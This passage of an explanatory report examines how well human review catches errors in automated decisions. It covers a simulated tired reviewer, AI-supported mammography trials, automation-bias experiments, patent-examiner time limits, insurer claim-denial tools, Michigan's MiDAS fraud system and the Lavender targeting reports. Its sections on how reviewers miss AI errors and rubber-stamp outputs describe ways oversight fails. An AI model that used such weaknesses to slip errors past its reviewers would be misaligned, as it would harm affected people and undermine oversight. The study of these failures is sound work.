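where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number that the reviewer can handle before getting tired. With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20 percent at the sixty-fifth, and it stays there.

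| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing 64 percent of the actions means reviewing 80 of 125. The other 45 have the lowest risk scores, so few are dangerous. If the reviewer has to check those as well, some of the dangerous actions come up later, when the reviewer is tired and misses more. These extra misses outnumber the dangerous actions caught among the 45.

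Without the assumed decline in reliability, reviewing more actions could only increase the number of dangerous ones caught. The curve also leaves out recovery, although a half-hour break was enough to restore performance in Mackworth's test.

Whether more review is safer depends on how reviewers' accuracy declines. In the 1997 mammography study used to test FALCON, radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. If a reviewer declined at that pace, and the 80 riskiest actions included 75 of the 83 dangerous ones, spread evenly among them, reviewing all 125 actions would catch about 59 dangerous ones. Reviewing only the riskiest 80 would catch about 55. More review would therefore be safer, the opposite of Turan's result.

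Results from Anthropic's testers, by contrast, slightly favor reviewing fewer actions. If a reviewer caught 17 percent of dangerous actions during the first 50 reviews and 5 percent after that, reviewing 80 actions would catch about nine dangerous ones, and reviewing all 125 would catch about eight. Roughly nine in ten dangerous actions would get through under either policy, so a reviewer like this is a poor safeguard at any threshold.

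Turan acknowledges that the simulation is probably too optimistic about a fresh reviewer, because real people make mistakes from the start. It also treats one person's judgment of what is dangerous as correct. Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. In the pragmatic role, the model labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with only 45 in the cautious role. Turan proposes replacing the assumed curve with one measured in real reviewers.

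## What happened when AI changed how much doctors review?

Turan's reviewer was simulated, but several breast screening programmes have tested a similar idea on real patients, using an AI system's risk score to reduce the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. Researchers can also learn a good deal about missed errors from screening, because a cancer that every reader overlooked is often discovered within a few years, whereas a wrongly refused insurance claim may never be.

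### How double reading works

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the procedure in Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. The two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists discuss the images in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In 2024 they discussed 7.2 percent of examinations and recalled 3.2 percent of the women. They found cancer in 0.63 percent of those screened, so about four in five recalls were false alarms.

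Double reading takes a lot of specialist time and still misses some cancers. Researchers measure the misses by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a radiologist could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of these on the earlier mammogram.

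### One reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

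About 90 percent of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out to about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a 45 percent cut, close to the 44 percent the researchers measured.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the women's outcomes over the following two years. The table combines these results with the counts that ecancer published.

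| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did little more than half as many readings, yet they found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. The AI group also had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. That margin was 20 percent more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18 percent, fell just below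 it.

The share of cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. If AI support had only brought forward the diagnosis of those 11, the share would have risen to about 77 percent, not 80.5. Some of the other 65 may have surfaced later, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Detecting overdiagnosed cancers raises the share without helping anyone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that MASAI's analyses covered neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, although the researchers reported these differences only descriptively.

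The rule depended on a score that concentrated cancers in a small group of mammograms. When researchers ran the version of the software used in MASAI on earlier mammograms, it gave the top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45 percent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. Two radiologists therefore still read the mammograms with most of the cancers, and the score could draw their attention to some that two unaided readers would have missed. The software both determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked the images, so the trial can't show how much each function contributed.

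MASAI also had favourable conditions. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. At least one radiologist read each mammogram. Gommers said the study did not support replacing health professionals with AI.

### No reader for low-risk examinations

The Spanish AITIC trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of Reina Sofía University Hospital, went further by testing a strategy in which low-risk examinations counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women.

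| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist workload | All examinations | About a third of them | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |

The recall rates and the share of examinations that radiologists read come from Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The increase in recalls failed the trial's non-inferiority test. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 9 to 20.6 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

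Recalls and detected cancers rose by about the same proportion. In a group of this size, doctors using the AI strategy would recall about 220 more women and find about 31 more cancers, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. With standard reading, they recall seven to eight women for each cancer they find. A recall under the AI strategy was therefore about as likely to reveal cancer as before, but more healthy women faced worry and further tests.

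The increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Detection and recall stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, although radiologists' workload fell by about the same amount with both types of imaging. The balance of benefits and false alarms in a screening programme might therefore be quite different depending on which type it uses.

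MASAI compared two groups of women, but AITIC applied both strategies to the same examinations. With this paired design, differences between the women can't explain the result, and a smaller trial can detect the same effect. It also exposes some of the AI system's mistakes. If the software cleared an examination and the radiologists doing standard reading found cancer in it, that cancer counted against the AI strategy.

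A paired trial also has drawbacks. Both strategies are tested on the same women, so researchers can't compare interval cancers between the strategies as MASAI did. Because radiologists read every examination for the standard strategy, the trial didn't show how a programme would work if nobody read the examinations the AI cleared.

### Cancers in the examinations that AI clears

AITIC's 15.2 percent increase in detection is a net figure, based on the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI support minus any they would have found among the cleared examinations. A programme could therefore find more cancers overall and still miss some that the old system would have caught.

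The number of cancers missed when AI clears examinations without a radiologist depends on the software and on where a programme sets the threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the AI scores of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the software had cleared every examination scored from 1 to 7, radiologists would not have seen 73 percent of the normal examinations and 26 of the 949 cancers (2.7 percent). Another 109 cancers with these scores were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, which double reading had missed anyway.

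In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated the choice of threshold using a different AI model and 114,229 American mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer.

| Share of examinations cleared | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 75% | 223 | 141 |

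Among the first 41,127 examinations that the model cleared, radiologists had caught one cancer per 1,371 examinations. Among the next 44,093, they had caught about one per 400. Each further reduction in workload therefore leads to more missed cancers than the one before.

Radiologists might make up for some of these losses by reading the remaining examinations better. Bernstein and colleagues calculated what would happen if radiologists found 30 percent of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in those examinations. The gains would offset all 30 lost cancers at the lower threshold, but at the higher one the net loss would still be 121 of the 141. The 30 percent is an assumption, and the model was weaker than the software in the Norwegian data, so the table is better evidence for how losses grow as the threshold rises than for how many to expect. Even where the totals balance, the additional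 cancers found and the cancers missed would be in different women.

### Several ways to use the same software

The trials in Sweden and Spain each tested one rule, while the GEMINI study in Aberdeen compared 17 ways of using an AI system in a British screening service. The study tested one of the 17 live on 10,889 women and simulated most of the others from the same data (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

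In the live part, two radiologists or other trained readers examined every mammogram without seeing the AI system's opinion. If they decided against a recall but the software recommended one, other staff looked again. These staff reviewed 1,345 examinations and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found another 106 cancers. Four of the 11 women had already gone through routine arbitration, in which extra readers settle doubtful cases, and had not been recalled.

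To reduce work as well, the researchers simulated removing the second reader whenever the first reader and the AI system agreed that no recall was necessary. This would have cut readings by 37 percent without missing any cancer that routine screening found. The study's main workflow combined this change with the extra review and would have found 10.4 percent more cancers with almost no change in recalls.

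The total number of readings fell by 31 percent when one person did the extra review, 25 percent with two people and 19 percent with three. The extra review covered 1,345 examinations, so each person added readings equal to about 6 percent of the routine number.

These figures leave out the 10.4 percent of examinations that the software received but excluded under its entry criteria. Those would still need two readers, so the best saving would fall from 31 percent to about 28 percent across all the examinations. A coding error also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. A service that cuts staff to match the AI system's expected savings therefore needs a plan for when the system isn't working.

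de Vries and colleagues assumed in their simulations that radiologists would read the same way when their workload changed and an AI system replaced their colleague. They acknowledge that they couldn't test this assumption. They also don't yet have three years of follow-up, so they can't say how many cancers the staff and the software both missed.

Results elsewhere are similar, but they come from different review rules. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI system found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. In a Danish programme, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened after it began using AI, while reading work fell by a third and recalls by a fifth. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculated an average across three prospective studies but advised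 against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

### Why fewer readings save less time

Reading is only one part of a radiologist's job, and AI can increase the other parts, so a programme that halves the number of readings doesn't halve its radiologists' work.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used British screening data to calculate what would have happened if AI had replaced one of the two readers. Ordinary readings would have fallen from 249,916 to 133,943, or 46.4 percent. But a person and an AI system disagree more often than two people do, so arbitration readings would have risen from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time would have fallen by only 32.1 percent, because the study's totals imply that it counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones.

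The readings that AI removes may also be the quick ones. Norwegian radiologists took an average of 41 seconds per reading, but half of their readings took no more than 25 seconds. If software removed 60 percent of the readings and those averaged 25 seconds each, it would save only 37 percent of the reading time and leave the radiologists with a harder set of images.

Hovda and colleagues estimated how much radiologist time Norway's 16 breast centres would save by replacing one of the two screening readers with AI. They allowed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Even at that rate, all the screening readings in 2024 took only 6.5 full-time years, or 9 percent of the radiologists' total work. Halving the readings would save 3.3 years, or 4.5 percent. The radiologists spent most of their time on other work, including consensus meetings, further tests on recalled women,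 and patients with symptoms.

Extra recalls could cancel this saving. Removing one reader saves a minute per examination, and each recall takes a radiologist about an hour. If AI led to one extra recall for every 60 women, the programme would save no time. Norway would reach that point if its recall rate rose from 3.2 to about 4.9 percent.

At Norwegian reading speeds, AITIC's strategy would save 76 seconds of reading per woman, but its extra recalls would add about 25 seconds of work, leaving a net saving of about 51 seconds.

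### When the AI system fails

In these screening studies, AI was usually right. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a study, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, that tested what happens when AI is often wrong. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50, and finally zero.

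The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The physicians did not accept every suggestion. When the AI system was 90 percent accurate, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it, so they must have overruled some correct answers. In the last stage, where every suggestion was wrong, they disagreed in more than half of the cases. Yet most didn't report that the system had deteriorated, so an organisation that relies on reviewers to report a failing system may not learn of the failure.

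One group had to form an opinion before seeing the AI system's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and people often suggest it as a remedy for automation bias. It did not improve performance here, and in the last stage this group got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI system's answer first.

The study included 48 physicians, so chance may account for part of that gap. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the last stage, so a physician's first opinion may have been unreliable. Judging first can help only if the person has a good basis for the judgment. The study tested a single skill, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

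Gradual failures may be even harder for individual reviewers to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate either figure.

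### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Sánchez reviews one of the clearest experiments on automation bias in mammography, run by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category that reflects how suspicious it looks. They believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

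| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was bad. Experience protected readers more in a small study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans where AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

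An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a case. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The missing prompts apparently reassured them. Under any selection rule, a low risk score can have the same effect on the one person who still reviews the case.

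Wrong AI advice may mislead even doctors who have studied AI. In a separate trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the effect.

Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing an AI suggestion with a colleague's opinion would therefore not make a review independent.

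### Why the results differ

Differences in how often AI was wrong explain part of the disagreement. The experiments measured what radiologists did when AI was wrong, while the screening trials averaged over all cases, most of which AI got right. The same radiologists could therefore produce both results. If Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists received wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, they would be correct about 62 percent of the time overall. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong and they responded the same way, they would be correct 78.5 percent of the time.

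The British experiment allows a similar calculation for cancers. AI prompts lowered detection by 32 percentage points among the cancers that the software missed. If the software missed one cancer in ten, this effect would lower overall detection by 3.2 points, and the prompts would have to raise detection of the other cancers by at least 3.6 points to make up for it. If it missed three in ten, they would have to raise it by almost 14 points. An accurate system can therefore raise overall detection even though it makes readers worse at catching its mistakes. Someone who looks only at the overall rate won't notice this harm until the system deteriorates.

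The AI system's role also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three roles: an independent reader, a tool that sorts cases, and an assistant that advises the radiologist before the decision. An independent reader doesn't influence the radiologist, as long as the radiologist can't see its answer. Sorting may change how readily radiologists recall women, because cancers are more common in the cases they receive (the prevalence effect in reverse). An assistant has the most opportunity to change a radiologist's correct opinion into a wrong one.

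In GEMINI, the AI system's opinion stayed hidden until the routine decision was final. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists saw a suggested answer while forming their own. MASAI falls between the two, because the software allocated readers and also marked the images. But a mark is easier to check than a conclusion, because it shows the radiologist where to look.

Evidence from other fields fits this distinction. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when software pointed out possible growths, and in 40.4 percent without it. In another trial, 50 physicians who worked through complex written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a flagged area quickly but needs almost as much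 reasoning to check a diagnosis as to make one, though the trials didn't test this explanation.

Readers also do better when they have evidence that doesn't come from the AI system. GEMINI's additional reviewers rejected 96 percent of the software's recommendations to recall. In more than half of those rejections, earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in another 30 percent the marked area looked benign. The reviewers were willing to overrule the software when they had something to compare its recommendation with, but it will take longer follow-up to show whether each rejection was correct.

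The physicians in the heart-sound study had much less to base a judgment on in the final stage, when the cues contradicted each other. An insurance reviewer who sees only the AI system's summary is in a similar position, even if the form asks for the reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's recommendation.

Regular use of AI may gradually weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their centres introduced it and some afterwards. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Bainbridge had predicted a similar loss of skill among plant operators. But the colonoscopy study covered only the three months before and after AI was introduced and had no comparison group, so different patients or other changes at the centres could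 also explain the fall.

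## What happens when each decision gets only seconds or minutes?

The best evidence that reviewers let more errors through when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. The applications were written by people, so the results show the effect of time, not automation bias. Reports from health insurance, public benefits and military targeting describe much shorter reviews of computer output, or none at all, but parts of these reports are still allegations.

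### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to check that an invention is new and not obvious. US law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The patent office sets the time allowed by technical field and pay grade, and each higher pay grade reduces it by 10 to 15 percent.

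In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the patent office decided between 2002 and 2012.

| Pay grade | Hours for an AI application | Hours for a compound tool | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
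| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The researchers compared each examiner's grant rates before and after promotion, so differences between lenient and strict examiners can't explain the result. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so promoted examiners don't receive better inventions. Because examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, the researchers could separate its effect from that of experience. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while an examiner stayed in the same grade, even though their salary kept rising. If experience or higher pay made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept climbing between promotions.

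Promoted examiners also searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of prior art found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by two to five percentage points between the lowest and highest grades, from an average of about 55 percent. Rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to write because the examiner has to piece together several documents, fell most consistently. If examiners had simply become lazier, they would probably have made fewer rejections of every kind.

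Frakes and Wasserman judged whether the extra patents were valid by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of the patents were approved by both foreign offices, but the rate was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

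The extra patents may have been weak, as a rough example shows. Suppose a cut in hours raises an examiner's grants from 60 to 70 per 100 applications, and the share of those grants that both foreign offices accept falls from 48 to 41 percent. The number accepted abroad stays at about 29, so hardly any of the ten extra patents would have been accepted there. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7.

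Promotions to the top two steps, however, also let examiners sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's approval. Frakes and Wasserman's follow-up on drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), therefore also used a reform unrelated to rank. In February 2010, the office gave every examiner two more hours for each application. Afterwards, the European office accepted a larger share of the US patents on secondary features of drugs, such as a new dosage or a capsule. Promotions lowered that share by almost ten points over the following year, although it had begun to recover by the end of that year.

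Neither change had a clear effect on patents for active ingredients, which examiners can check more easily with tools that search for chemical structures. That sample was small, but the pattern suggests that extra time matters most when the question is hard. The reform is an imperfect test because the office also changed how it credited and appraised examiners' work in 2010.

In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman conclude that giving patent examiners more time would save more on later lawsuits and applications than it would cost. They estimate that doubling examination time would cost $660 million. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that discusses new legal scholarship, finds that estimate plausible but asks whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality.

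### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of 2022. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each would have taken 30,000 hours, enough to occupy about 100 doctors full time for those two months.

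Cigna's PxDx system relied on a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. A computer picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one said signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds. The doctors had the authority many states' laws require for a medical denial, but by this account they had no information that could have led them to a different decision.

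Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and reviews claims only after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In a later statement quoted in Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025), the company added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A fixed list is much simpler than the AI systems described earlier, but the case is still relevant because a person had to approve a computer's output in bulk.

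Nobody has published an error rate for these denials. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals would reveal few mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

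The low appeal rate also reduces what a review is worth to the company. If Cigna wrongly denies a $350 claim, the patient loses $350. But if one patient in 20 appeals, Cigna repays an average of only $17.50 per wrong denial, even if every appeal succeeds. Former executives said that a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so a careful review couldn't pay for itself by avoiding these repayments. Before PxDx, Cigna had simply paid many small claims. It added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year.

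Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that doctors' raises and bonuses depended partly on how fast they completed reviews. Cigna replied that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors' work, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

The lawsuits haven't settled any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California dismissed some of the legal claims in spring 2025 and let others continue. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met that promise. The judge disagreed, writing that the plan's wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the complaint could proceed and didn't determine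 what Cigna's doctors had done. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx hadn't denied the insurance claims of three of the plaintiffs.

By August 2026 the two sides had exchanged most of their documents, including almost 2.1 million pages from Cigna. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed filing written arguments from October 2026 to March 2027 on whether the case can become a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

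### UnitedHealth and the 90 percent figure

UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that compares patients with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely circulated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals but that only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means two appeals and about two reversals. The figure can't be the tool's error rate, because it leaves out the other 998 denials, and any number of those could be wrong.

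Appeals provide somewhat more evidence about the wider industry. Potter, a critic of health insurers, cites figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health programme for older Americans. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so the plans reversed roughly one denial in ten. Not all of these decisions involved AI, and some reversals may have followed new medical documents. The insurance broker NFP cites a US Senate committee report that found AI-based claims tools had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

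The allegations about nH Predict are more about whether staff could depart from its predictions than about how much time they had. According to Potter, internal documents showed that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they would have had the same reason to follow the prediction even with more time for each file.

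UnitedHealth's plan documents, like Cigna's, said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In 2025 a judge allowed the patients to pursue contract claims on that basis, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues). An order of 9 March 2026 required the company to hand over a broad range of documents on its use of AI, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* (the law firm ArentFox Schiff). In September, the court was still extending deadlines for expert evidence (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

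### Fraud findings without a reviewer in Michigan

Michigan's case is better documented because the state later reviewed some of the decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims, including some dating back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in roughly that period. The state found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of the cases it reviewed.

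MiDAS decided many cases with no reviewer. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people this way, according to Government Technology. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other fraud findings, where the error rate was lower but "still significant". The difference in error rates doesn't show how much the staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. "Some involvement" could also mean either a full investigation or a single click.

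Appeals gave an early sign that something was wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. That April, the auditor also found that the agency hadn't properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. The missed appeals also meant there was less evidence that the system was failing.

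A shortage of reviewers can't explain why the errors continued for almost two years. Only one in 1,000 of the hypothetical insurer's claims is wrong, so it needs thousands of random checks to be reasonably sure of finding an error. At an error rate of 93 percent, two careful checks would have had a more than 99 percent chance of finding an error.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace its "antiquated" pandemic-era technology.

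### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegations concern Lavender, an AI system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources in *'Lavender'*. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm the person was male.

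Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes the magazine's report that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700, though this doesn't show how many of them the army attacked. The check that the source described could catch only the mistake of marking a woman, so it would miss a male civilian marked in error however long the officer looked.

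The army rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts", who must independently verify that each target is lawful. The army did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*. The army may be describing its rules, while the other account describes what officers did, since officers under pressure can skip an examination the army requires. The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

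If the reports are accurate, the number of targets may have mattered as much as the officers' attention. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue all played a part. The scholars Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), argue that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point" of such systems. An army with that aim would have little reason to give its reviewers more time.

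The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice during the first weeks of a war, not an average of logged times. It can't establish how long people spend on each target in 2026, or with other systems such as Project Maven, which supplies AI targeting to the US military. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum time.

### Would more time have helped?

Only the patent studies test this directly, because they compare the same examiners with more and less time. Even in these studies, the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of incentives, because the patent office enforces its time allowances through a quota that it monitors every two weeks. An examiner who spends longer on one application has to make up the hours on others or fall behind.

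At Cigna, a longer review would have helped only if the doctor had also opened the patient's file. The company would then have needed far more doctors, the expense PxDx avoided. The short review time was therefore probably more a result of the company's incentives than a separate cause of errors. With nH Predict, if the allegations are true, the target would have discouraged staff from acting on what they found. In Michigan, many cases had no reviewer, so allowing more time per review would not have helped them.

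Lack of time helps explain which way the errors go. A patent examiner who runs out of time grants the patent, because the law requires it unless there is a reason to reject the application. A Cigna doctor with a batch of unread claims signs the denials. An organisation that can't provide enough review can still make the less harmful outcome the default for cases nobody has looked at properly. For small medical bills, that might mean paying them, as Cigna often did before PxDx.

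## How can an organisation tell whether its review works, and improve it?

Michigan's system had run for almost two years before the state rechecked its fraud findings and learned how often they were wrong. An organisation can learn this much sooner if it tests its reviewers while they work.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change or refuse. It mixes three quantities:

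override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

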